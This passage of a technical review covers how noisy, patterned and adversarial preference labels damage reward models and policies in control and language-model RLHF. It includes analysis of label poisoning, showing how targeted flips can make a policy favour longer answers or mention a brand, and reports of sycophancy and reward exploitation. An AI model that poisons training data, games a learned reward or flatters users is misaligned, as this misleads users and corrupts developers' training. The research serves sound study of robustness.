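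| Twice as many, 30% wrong | 160: 431 | 640: 165 | 3,200: 22% |
| Standard number, 30% wrong | 80: 230 | 320: 125 | 1,600: 18% |

For Walker and Quadruped, they very nearly do. The second row is out of order in both columns, but the discrepancy is about what chance would produce with five runs per setting. Quadruped looks fragile mainly because 2,000 labels were barely enough for it. Its return fell by half when the labels' value dropped from 2,000 to 1,280, whereas Walker's fell by only 15% after the same proportional cut. Whether this counts as an effect of difficulty depends partly on definition. A harder task may need more labels, but a developer who supplied them could expect it to be about as robust to conflicting labels as an easier one.

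Button Press does not fit the pattern. The agent without label filtering succeeded 26% of the time with labels equivalent to 7,200 clean ones, but 93% of the time with labels equivalent to only 6,400, a difference of about four times its standard error. Lack of information cannot be the reason. Labels at 20% error contained enough information to learn the task, since Cheng and colleagues' own agent, which filters out suspect labels, succeeded 92% of the time when trained on 10,000 of them.

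PEBBLE's reward model may have memorised the wrong labels, as Nishimori and colleagues' network seems to have done with pictures of digits. If so, the error rate would matter however many labels there were, which would explain why doubling the labels at a 20% error rate raised success on Button Press by less than five points.

The conversion into clean labels is approximate. The factor it uses works best when clean labels on a pair are fairly evenly split, but this scripted teacher always preferred the better clip before any labels were reversed. Flips may therefore do more harm here than the table implies, which could explain part of the drop on Button Press. It would not explain why Walker, with the same kind of teacher, follows the expected order so closely.

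### Sparse rewards

When a task rarely gives reward, most labels give little information about what the agent should do. Two random clips of Montezuma's Revenge usually both contain no points, so the scripted teacher marks them as equal. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of such labels in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Suppose that only 2% of 6,800 pairs, the largest number Ibarz and colleagues used, include a clip with any points. The reward model then has just 136 labels from which to learn about scoring. If 10% of them are wrong, 122 correct ones remain, which might still be enough. The 6,664 pairs without points would be the greater danger. If annotators also picked a winner by mistake in 10% of those, they would add 666 false preferences, more than five for every correct preference about scoring. False preferences in random directions cancel out over many labels, but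 with a few thousand clips the reward model could easily learn a high reward for some harmless corner of a room.

Sparse rewards may well be part of the reason Montezuma's Revenge is so sensitive, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. Private Eye has equally sparse rewards, but it could not have shown much damage from noise because preference labels already made agents there worse than imitating a human player did. Adding automatic labels that favoured the human's play prevented this, but Ibarz and colleagues left those labels out of the noise test. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotators also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and this produced a passive agent. Labelling mistakes therefore explain only part of the poor result with human labels.

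None of these studies compared sparse and frequent rewards on the same task. Lee and colleagues left sparse rewards out of their benchmark because sparse rewards make exploration harder, and all three of Páez Franco's tasks give frequent rewards.

### Long horizons

An agent that plans far ahead adds up many learned rewards, so small errors can accumulate. Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on how much. Let δ be the average error in the learned reward over the situations the agent meets, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight given to each step's reward relative to the step before. The error in the agent's estimate of its total future reward is then at most:

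δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

Cheng and colleagues set γ = 0.99 in all their experiments, so the estimate can be wrong by up to 100 times the error in a single step.

Páez Franco's tasks are also hard to compare because the agents used different discount factors. The Pendulum agent trained with a discount factor of 0.91, which by the formula allows errors to grow at most 11-fold. The other two agents used 0.999, which allows errors to grow up to 1,000-fold. This could have made those two agents more vulnerable to the same errors in the reward. The discount factors were chosen while tuning the algorithm, and every episode had the same length on all three tasks.

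But the theorem gives only a worst case, and the worst case can be harmless. If the learned reward is too high by exactly δ at every step, the agent's value estimates are all too high by δ / (1 − γ), but its choices in a task of fixed length do not change. Damage depends on whether the errors favour bad behaviour over good, and random errors on different steps partly cancel. If the discount factor measures the horizon, a long horizon also cannot explain the differences between Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Hammer, because all four had the same discount factor.

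### When a bad reward shapes the next questions

In control tasks, annotators usually compare clips of the agent's own recent behaviour. If early labels are wrong, the agent learns the wrong behaviour, and its next clips show little worth comparing. For example, if a robot has learned to lie on its back, labels on its clips give the reward model almost no information about walking, even when they are correct. Most of the language-model experiments described earlier lack this feedback loop, because the researchers collected all the pairs before training began.

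Cheng and colleagues observed something like the start of this loop in PEBBLE, which first teaches the agent to move in varied ways and then switches to the learned reward. Performance dropped sharply at the switch, particularly with noisy labels. They attribute the drop to the network that estimates future reward. PEBBLE resets this network at the switch and then trains it using a reward model that was itself trained on only a few labels, some of them wrong, so the network's poor estimates erase the useful behaviour the agent learned during exploration.

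To soften the switch, they gave the reward model some initial training during exploration and kept the estimating network. This change alone helped only modestly. On Walker, it raised the return from 749 to 821 at a 10% error rate and from 431 to 483 at 30%. On Button Press, it made almost no difference at 10% and raised success only from 22% to 26% at 30%, whereas filtering the labels without this change raised success to 65%. The drop at the switch therefore explains little of the damage on Button Press, where wrong labels in the reward model's training data seem to matter much more.

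Continued labelling can also correct the reward model's mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful Atari runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. They had found behaviour that earned a high learned reward but a low game score. When labelling continued during training, the teacher could mark this behaviour down as soon as it appeared. Even then, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy.

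This is perhaps the best argument that hard tasks should suffer more. A frozen reward failed worst in the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had chosen for their difficulty, so agents in hard games may depend more on later labels to correct earlier errors. However, the scripted teacher made no mistakes in that comparison. None of these studies isolated the effect of the loop, which would require training one agent on labels for its own clips and another on labels for a fixed set of clips, with the same share of wrong labels in both.

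Active selection may strengthen the loop. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs on which the reward models are uncertain brings in more pairs whose two options a teacher considers equally good. On Quadruped, this still produced better agents than choosing at random. But with a Bradley-Terry teacher such as Páez Franco's, more close pairs also mean more wrong labels. Two experiments with the same added flip rate can therefore have different shares of conflicting labels if they choose pairs differently.

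### Harder comparisons for language models

Language models allow a different test because the same reward model can be scored on both easy and hard comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on seven-step labels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better" with a tie in the middle. They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels in two ways. When they moved labels by one step, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. The original labels gave 84.3%. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones also did no visible harm, and the models still learned something useful when half were random.

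These corruption rates reverse far fewer labels than they suggest. Moving a label one step can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference, even when 100% of the labels are moved. A random replacement lands on the opposite side of the scale about three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of them, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. In the experiments with ordinary flips, most of the reward models also kept most of their accuracy at similar reversal rates.

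An average can hide lost accuracy on the hardest comparisons. With the original labels, Afsharrad and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-based model correctly ranked 94% of ordinary chat pairs, 90% of safety pairs, 80% of reasoning pairs and 73% of a harder set of chat pairs. The average weights the four categories equally, so a four-point loss on the hard chat pairs would lower it by only one point. Accuracy on the hard pairs also starts just 23 points above guessing, so it has less room to fall.

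The number of labels seems to matter too. Flipped labels made reasoning accuracy collapse in Duan and colleagues' Gemma 2 2B reward model, but ten times as many labels almost entirely prevented this. Unless the difference between the runs was chance, this suggests that reasoning isn't fragile simply because it is difficult. Both studies measured how well reward models rank finished answers, without training policies on easy and hard prompts to see which lost more.

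### Is complexity itself the cause?

Harder tasks probably don't suffer more from conflicting labels, at least in control tasks with a fixed error rate. Button Press and Hammer use the same simulated arm, but agents trained with correct labels do much better on one than the other. With PEBBLE, the easier task lost more performance at a 20% error rate. The results for Walker and Quadruped fit the idea that harder tasks suffer more, but they also vary with the number of labels each task needs. Montezuma's Revenge fits it too, and it combines sparse rewards, difficult exploration and long delays between actions and rewards.

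A convincing test would change one property of a single task. For example, an experimenter could give the same total reward either at every step or only at the end of an episode. Each version would get enough clean labels to reach, say, 90% of the score possible with the true reward, and the experimenter would then reverse the same share of labels in both. Páez Franco suggests measuring complexity and relating it to the loss of performance. This would also help, but only if the number of labels and the teacher's settings no longer varied with the task.

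The main effect of difficulty may be that annotators make more mistakes on harder tasks, which experiments with a fixed error rate leave out. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors mislabelled 5–10% of Atari clips. When Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a simulated one-legged robot's attempts at backflips, nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert-designed reward function. Some of those disagreements may reflect a different idea of a good backflip. But if even half were mistakes, the students' error rate was about 20%. At that rate, PEBBLE lost between 44% and 78% of its score on the four tasks in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

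## Does it matter which labels are wrong?

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. Random flips weaken every preference but do not reverse it unless they hit more than half the labels. If the same number of flips all fall on one kind of pair, the reward model can learn the opposite of what the developers wanted on those pairs, while its overall accuracy still looks good. Experiments with flips tied to response length show this kind of damage. Other patterns of error, including mistakes on pairs of responses that are close in quality, often did no more harm than random flips.

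### One flip rate, two different rewards

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 pairs, one answer is correct, the other is wrong, and both are the same length. In the other 100, both answers are correct but one is needlessly long. The true reward gives 2 points for being correct and 1 point for being short. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so 88% of labels on the first kind of pair favour the correct answer, and 73% on the second kind favour the short one.

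| Labels reversed | Learned value of being correct | Learned value of being short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100, spread evenly over all pairs | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| 100, all on the pairs that differ in length | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The last two rows have the same flip rate, 10%. When the flips are spread evenly, the reward model still gives higher scores to correct answers and to short ones. When they are concentrated, it gives higher scores to long answers, yet it still ranks 90% of similar held-out pairs correctly. The policy can then pad its answer to any prompt, so errors on a tenth of the training pairs can affect all its answers.

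*When Human Preferences Flip* notes that the flip formula applies to each pair separately, with that pair's own flip probability in place of ε. If that probability exceeds one half, the majority preference on the pair reverses, regardless of the average flip probability across the dataset. In the example, reversing a random 60 of the 100 labels about length, or 6% of the whole dataset, would make the learned value of being short −0.19.

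A biased annotator can reverse a preference with even fewer errors. The flips in this formula change labels in both directions, so some of them correct earlier mistakes. An annotator who likes long answers changes only the labels that would have favoured the short one. Since 73 of the 100 labels about length favour the short answer, changing 24 of them is enough to give the long answer a majority.

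This kind of bias is also harder to notice. If annotators treat every long answer as worth 2 extra points, their labels are consistent with each other and fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with the wrong reward. Collecting more labels helps when the errors are random flips, but here more labels from the same people only bring the reward model's estimate closer to the wrong value.

Reversing the order of two answers does almost no harm if they are almost equally good. The harm depends on how much the answers differ in true reward and on how easily the policy can produce more of whatever the reward model has learned to score highly.

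### Flips that follow length

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips chosen to make shorter responses look better. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO, an earlier noise-resistant version (Dr.DPO), and their own method, GAPO. The table gives the share of test pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | DPO, length flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, length flips | GAPO, random flips | GAPO, length flips |
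|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels by length eliminated nearly all of DPO's advantage over guessing, whereas reversing 40% at random eliminated about half. DPO's 51.7% score with 10% length flips may be partly bad luck, because it did better with 20% and 30%. But averaged over the four flip rates, it scored 53% with length flips and 60% with random ones.

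The one-half condition doesn't obviously predict such a large drop. Suppose the longer response originally won 55% of pairs, and the 10% of labels to reverse were chosen at random from those pairs. Only 18% of them would be flipped, so a model that could judge quality well would still rank responses correctly. But Pythia ranked only 63% of pairs correctly even without flips. Length is much easier to learn than quality, and the flips would have cut the longer response's share of wins from 55% to 45%. A reward model that cannot tell good long responses from bad ones would then learn a slight preference for shorter responses, because longer ones lose the majority of pairs overall.

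Dr.DPO's accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. On the same assumption, a model that always preferred the shorter response would rank 45% of test pairs correctly, about the same as Dr.DPO at a 40% flip rate.

### Flips that reverse a whole region of the data

*When Human Preferences Flip* used a more extreme design, in which a pair's features fully determined whether its label was flipped. It gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the average length of the two responses, the difference in length, and how predictable the text was to the language model. It then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8 and left the rest unchanged, adjusting the formula until the reversed labels made up the target share of the data.

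If DPO learns the reversed order inside the region and the right order elsewhere, its accuracy on clean test pairs should fall linearly as the region grows. This prediction assumes that pairs inside the region are as easy to rank as the others. The next table compares it with the results for Pythia-1B.

| Share of labels reversed | UltraFeedback, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured | HH_Golden, predicted | HH_Golden, measured |
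|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 68.2% | – | 98.9% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 79.3% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 55.4% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 53.6% | 51.9% | 59.8% | 58.6% |

The match is close, and there is no flat stretch at low flip rates. Memorising random flips can also produce a straight line, as seems to have happened in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment with digits, but here the model saw each pair only once. The main experiments had no random flips for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from concentrating the errors.

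A policy's accuracy at ranking pairs did not reliably predict the quality of the text it wrote. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different sources, the DPO policy's win rate against its starting model fell from 87% to 34% when 10% of labels were wrong, though it still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% at a flip rate of 20%, then rose to about 64% at 30% and 40%. Larger models' win rates also fell between flip rates of 20% and 40%, from 63% to 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46% to 35% for Mistral-7B.

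The length features in this study don't record which response is longer. The study can therefore flip labels on pairs of long responses, or on pairs very unequal in length, but its flips don't consistently favour the longer or the shorter response. That makes them a different test from Cho and colleagues' length flips, and a less direct model of an annotator who likes long answers.

### Patterned errors in simulated control

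Li and colleagues tested the widest range of error patterns. A scripted teacher compared pairs of clips of simulated robots, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of its labels, using several rules to choose which ones. Two rules chose the pairs with the most similar clips, based on either the recorded movements or a neural network's compressed summary of them. A third chose the pairs that differed most in the force at the robot's joints. A fourth chose pairs whose clips the current reward model scored almost equally, and hybrid rules combined this rule with one of the others.

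They trained agents with PEBBLE, which treats every label as correct, and with Cheng and colleagues' RIME, which discards or reverses labels that strongly contradict its reward model's predictions. The table gives average returns over five runs with 30% of labels wrong.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Walker: RIME | Walker: PEBBLE | HalfCheetah: RIME | HalfCheetah: PEBBLE | Quadruped: RIME | Quadruped: PEBBLE |
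|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 535 | 473 | 466 | 313 | 130 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 361 | 381 | 399 | 214 | 136 |
| Similar summaries | 663 | 196 | 369 | 490 | 230 | 185 |
| Different joint forces | 625 | 209 | 440 | 307 | 216 | 127 |
| Nearly equal predicted reward | 498 | 280 | 182 | 322 | 195 | 146 |
| Similar movements and nearly equal predicted reward | 369 | 391 | 295 | 514 | 156 | 154 |
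| Similar summaries and nearly equal predicted reward | 267 | 428 | 433 | 440 | 150 | 102 |
| Different joint forces and nearly equal predicted reward | 338 | 216 | 403 | 356 | 130 | 149 |

No pattern of wrong labels is worst in every case. Many of these averages could be off by 50 to 100 points, so small differences mean little, but RIME and PEBBLE seem to have opposite weaknesses. On Walker, reversing the pairs with the greatest contrast in joint force harmed RIME less than random flips did, but harmed PEBBLE much more than random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can easily detect errors with such an obvious pattern. PEBBLE does not check for errors, and it scored lower with these pairs reversed than with random flips in 10 of 12 combinations of task and flip rate. This may be because moving well takes force, so reversing these pairs teaches the agent to move weakly.

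Errors on close pairs have the opposite effect. When the reward model predicts nearly equal rewards for both options, a false label doesn't contradict it, so RIME has no basis for flagging the label. On HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong, when the errors fell on pairs with both similar movements and nearly equal predicted rewards, RIME's return was 0.04 and PEBBLE's was 280. PEBBLE's return with random flips at that rate was 234, so these errors were no worse than random ones for PEBBLE, which has no protection against false labels.

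The individual results seem to overstate how much the pattern of errors matters for PEBBLE. Averaged over the seven patterns in the table, its return was within 15% of its return with random flips in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and flip rate. The exception was Walker at 30%, where its return averaged 297 with patterned errors and 535 with random ones. RIME's results varied more, from less than half its return with random flips to about 40% above it.

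Li and colleagues report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of HalfCheetah settings, 63% of Walker settings and 56% of Quadruped settings. They compared four methods, so a method exactly as good as the others would miss first place 75% of the time, and only the HalfCheetah figure counts against RIME. They also found that patterned errors usually did more harm than random ones, but they compared up to eight patterns with the same five random-flip runs. If those runs went unusually well, every pattern would look more harmful than it is.

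They also tested RIME on three robotic-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where the contrast rule used the arm's movement instead of joint force. On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, the return was 1,238 with random flips, 2,907 when the errors fell on pairs with different arm movements, and 68 when they fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards. On Hammer with only 10% of labels wrong, errors on similar clips did far more damage than random ones, cutting the return from 4,058 to 1,378. Mistakes on similar clips are therefore not always harmless.

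The clearest case of patterned errors doing little harm came from an AI labeller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can interpret images, compared pairs of pictures of a pole balanced on a cart and mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs. An agent trained on these labels still learned the task, with a return of −201, where zero would be ideal. When the same share of labels was flipped at random instead, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs where the pole was at nearly the same angle, so its labels still penalised letting the pole fall. In a harder task with a football, the model mislabelled 46.3% of the pairs, and no agent learned from either its labels or the randomly flipped ones.

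### Why the type of noise made no difference in one study

Gao and colleagues concluded from their summarisation and dialogue experiments that the effect of noise depends on its rate, not its type. Their three types behaved alike because they all meet the one-half condition. Random flips below 50%, Bradley-Terry choices at any temperature and independent noise in the gold scores all leave the better response more likely to win on every pair, so with enough labels none of them can reverse a preference.

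None of the three has a consistent direction either. Their errors favour long responses about as often as short ones, so they tend to cancel across the dataset instead of adding up to a preference for some feature. Cho and colleagues' length flips all push the same way, and errors are most dangerous when they push consistently towards something the policy can easily produce. PEBBLE's results suggest that a consistent direction matters as much as the flip rate on individual pairs, since reversing every label on the closest pairs did PEBBLE little extra harm on average.

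### From a slight human bias to a strong policy bias

A preference for length is the best-known candidate among human annotators, although part of it is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them. Correcting for length can therefore remove real information. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

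The same review reports that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length skew in preference data. The solution to the standard objective shows how this can happen. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the learned rewards differ by only 0.2. With β = 0.1, a policy that began by writing both equally often will write the longer one 88% of the time. A skew this small can make the policy's answers longer overall if it favors length on most prompts.

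Some amplification happens earlier, in the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models. On average across the five features, the reward models' choices correlated at +0.36 with the exaggerated feature, while people's choices correlated at −0.12. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

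The reward models' training data contained only a slight skew towards jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. For lists the figure was 65.5%, and the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time in the test. People also liked those lists, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs. A strong preference for a feature therefore does not by itself show that a reward model has learned an error.

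### When annotators prefer agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, raises the same difficulty, because agreeing with a correct user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response supported it. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

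| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the view that annotators generally reward flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own questions, voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral claims. The dataset's overall figure of 8.6 points hides this problem, just as an average flip rate would. The responses also differed in other ways, so not every vote for the more agreeable one was a mistake.

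Correct labels can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may rightly reward agreement and still teach the model that agreement is good in general.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a learned reward will favour agreement. They consider prompts that contain a false belief, and pairs in which one response endorses the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, p is the share of annotators who prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the reward favours endorsement on average exactly when this quantity is positive:

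B = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward can favour correction even when most annotators prefer endorsement on most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for endorsement. Suppose annotators compare one correcting answer with ten endorsing ones. Nine of the endorsing answers each win 56% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 5% of the time. B is then −0.08, so the reward slightly favours correction.

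Random flips can change that result. At a flip rate of 25%, the nine mild preferences shrink to 53% and the tenth endorsement's share rises to 27.5%. B becomes +0.01, so the reward now slightly favours endorsement. Random flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so they can tip a reward towards a mild bias already in the labels by weakening the strong objections that had outweighed it.

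Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour sycophantic responses. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 responses endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them with the reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers drew more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The effect also depends on the starting model, because if it almost always corrects the user, there are few endorsing responses for training to amplify. The experiment tested finished reward models, so it shows that this bias exists and predicts behaviour, but not that annotators caused it.

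Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, but the three datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions. In addition, HH-RLHF's workers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests, yet that dataset shows only a small bias on invalid moral claims.

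AI labellers can acquire a similar bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that made an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges told either to emphasise or to suppress each value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge emphasised these values than when it suppressed them. With values chosen at random, emphasis raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

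## How much damage can deliberately chosen false labels do?

Deliberately chosen false labels can do several times the damage of the same number of random flips. In a 2026 experiment that reversed 30% of the labels, targeted flips moved the trained policy about seven times as far from its clean-label version as random ones did. An attacker who wants one specific change, such as longer answers, can succeed with a much smaller share of false labels. Most of these studies, though, let the attacker see the whole dataset and alter any label, which few real annotators could do.

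### An attacker with a budget

In the contamination model, an adversary chooses which labels to alter, rather than labels being flipped at random. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) defines the model for preference data. An attacker inspects the finished dataset of N pairs and may then alter up to εN of them in any way, changing the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. Most experiments let the attacker change only the labels.

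In the presidential example, suppose 1% of the pairs in a large dataset compare an answer naming Ramaphosa with one naming Zuma, and 88% of the labels on those pairs favour Ramaphosa. An attacker who switches 39 of every 100 labels on those pairs from Ramaphosa to Zuma gives Zuma a majority by altering only 0.39% of the dataset. Flipping 0.39% of the dataset's labels at random would lower Ramaphosa's share only from 88% to 87.7%.

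### Why more data need not help

Suppose mentioning a particular brand has no effect on an answer's quality, so honest labels favour answers that mention it half the time. Random flips leave that share at 50% on average, though chance moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.05 points with a million. An attacker who changes a tenth of the labels, always in the brand's favour, raises the share to 60% in both datasets. The larger dataset makes the false preference look more certain without reducing it. With β = 0.1, a policy that began by mentioning the brand half the time would end up mentioning it 98% of the time.

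No training method can fully undo the damage from deliberately chosen false labels. If 60% of honest labels favour answer A over answer B in one population and only 40% do in another, an attacker who chooses a tenth of the labels to flip can make both datasets split evenly. No method can then tell which answer is better, even with unlimited labels, because the datasets are identical. An attacker who flips 10% of labels can hide any true reward gap up to 0.41, and one who flips 25% can hide any gap up to 1.10. Random flips at a known rate also shrink the measured preference, but a developer with enough labels can reverse that shrinkage exactly.

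More data helps if the attacker controls a fixed number of labels rather than a fixed share. A thousand false labels make up 10% of a dataset of 10,000 labels but only 0.1% of a dataset of a million.

### How the policy's shortfall grows

Mandal and colleagues designed training methods for the contamination model and proved limits on how much true reward the resulting policy can lose. Their methods fit the reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of labels that it can explain best. In practice, they fit a reward, drop the labels that are least likely under it, and refit until the result stops improving. When the data cover behaviour less completely, the methods also keep a set of rewards consistent with the remaining labels and train a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

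The guarantee depends on data coverage, meaning how well the recorded comparisons span the features that determine reward. If a feature hardly varies in the data, a few false labels can determine its estimated effect on reward.

| What the comparisons must cover | How the limit grows with ε | Effect of cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | Almost in proportion to ε | About 40 times smaller |
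| The features on which a good policy depends | ε^(1/4) when ε is small | About 3 times smaller |
| Those features, plus the good policy's average behaviour | √ε | 10 times smaller |

The first rate is close to the best possible, since the argument about identical datasets shows that an error proportional to ε is unavoidable. The other two are rates that particular methods achieve, and a better method might improve on them. Mandal and colleagues attribute the ε^(1/4) rate to their method's use of an existing robust learning algorithm only as a source of estimated values.

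All three results assume that rewards and the environment's behaviour are linear in a known list of features, that the developers know an upper limit on ε, and that the dataset is large enough for contamination to outweigh ordinary sampling error. Beyond that size, extra data doesn't lower the limits on damage. These limits are too loose to predict actual damage. For a task with 10 steps and 10 features at 1% contamination, the √ε formula gives a limit of 316 even with every unstated constant set to 1, but the total reward in that task can vary by only about 63.

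Dropping poorly fitting labels can also make a bias worse. In the brand example, the labels that fit worst are honest ones favouring the answer without the brand. Dropping a tenth of the dataset would remove a quarter of these labels and raise the share favouring the branded answer from 60% to 67%. The guarantee still holds, because it only limits the size of the error.

### When the number of false labels grows slowly

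Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, try to recover the reward despite false labels. Their method, R3M, gives every label its own correction δ, which it adds to the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + δ)

Training adds a penalty of λ times the size of each correction, so most corrections stay at zero. A developer can treat a large correction as a sign that the reward model can't explain the label and that the label may be wrong. The corrections also limit how strongly any label can push the scores. If the reward model scores Ramaphosa 2 points above Zuma, a label for Zuma normally pushes the two scores together with strength 0.88. With λ = 0.3, the correction absorbs part of the mismatch and the strength falls to 0.3.

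The theorem covers one-step decisions with a finite number of prompts and answers. If s of the n labels are outliers and there are M combinations of prompt and answer, then with high probability:

squared reward error ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s + C·M)/n

Here C is a constant, and γ depends on how large the rewards and the annotators' biases can be. The error is weighted toward answers that annotators compared often. If the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset, for example as √n, the limit on the error falls to zero as labels accumulate. If outliers remain a fixed share ε, the limit levels off at 16ε/γ². Since γ is never above 0.25, this value is at least 2.56 when the share is 1%, so the theorem guarantees little against an attacker who corrupts a constant share of the labels. The theorem also assumes that every bias is bounded, which excludes an annotator who is certain to choose the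 wrong answer.

The theorem doesn't show that R3M is better than standard training either. Its proof sets the penalty so high that no correction can reduce the total loss, because a correction of size δ lowers a label's loss by at most δ and adds a penalty of exactly δ. Every correction stays at zero, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The theorem therefore shows that standard training also recovers the reward when outliers are bounded and become rare enough. The evidence for R3M's advantage comes from its experiments, which used lower penalties.

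### Reversing the clearest pairs

In one test, Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs of clips with the largest differences in true reward. This is an extreme kind of human error, but an attacker might also want it. They trained three simulated robots with PPO, using ten random seeds per setting. The table gives returns relative to an agent trained on the true reward. The first share comes from the paper, and the other two follow from its formula.

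| Share reversed | HalfCheetah: standard | HalfCheetah: R3M | Ant: standard | Ant: R3M | Hopper: standard | Hopper: R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, agents could still learn with one label in eight wrong but learned almost nothing with one in four wrong. A simple calculation suggests why the drop is so steep. If reward differences between clips follow a bell curve and the reward model has a single feature to learn, the 24% of pairs with the largest differences contain half of the total difference. Flipping the labels on more than 24% of pairs, starting with the largest differences, makes the model learn the opposite reward. Random flips would have to affect more than 50% of pairs to do the same. The paper did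 not test uniform random flips on these tasks, so it has no measured comparison at the same share of wrong labels.

R3M scored higher in eight of the nine settings, but it did not restore good performance on HalfCheetah or Ant at 25%. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, particularly on Hopper, where both methods did badly throughout.

Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO on Llama 2 7B, using two public datasets without adding label errors. The combination's win rate against the starting model was 64% on dialogue, compared with 60% for plain DPO, and 62% on summarisation, compared with 58%. With 800 test prompts per task, each lead is a little under two standard errors. R3M also stayed ahead when the researchers flipped some labels at random. It gave non-zero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels,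 but these percentages depend on the chosen penalty, so they are not estimates of the error rate.

### Five per cent of labels and longer answers

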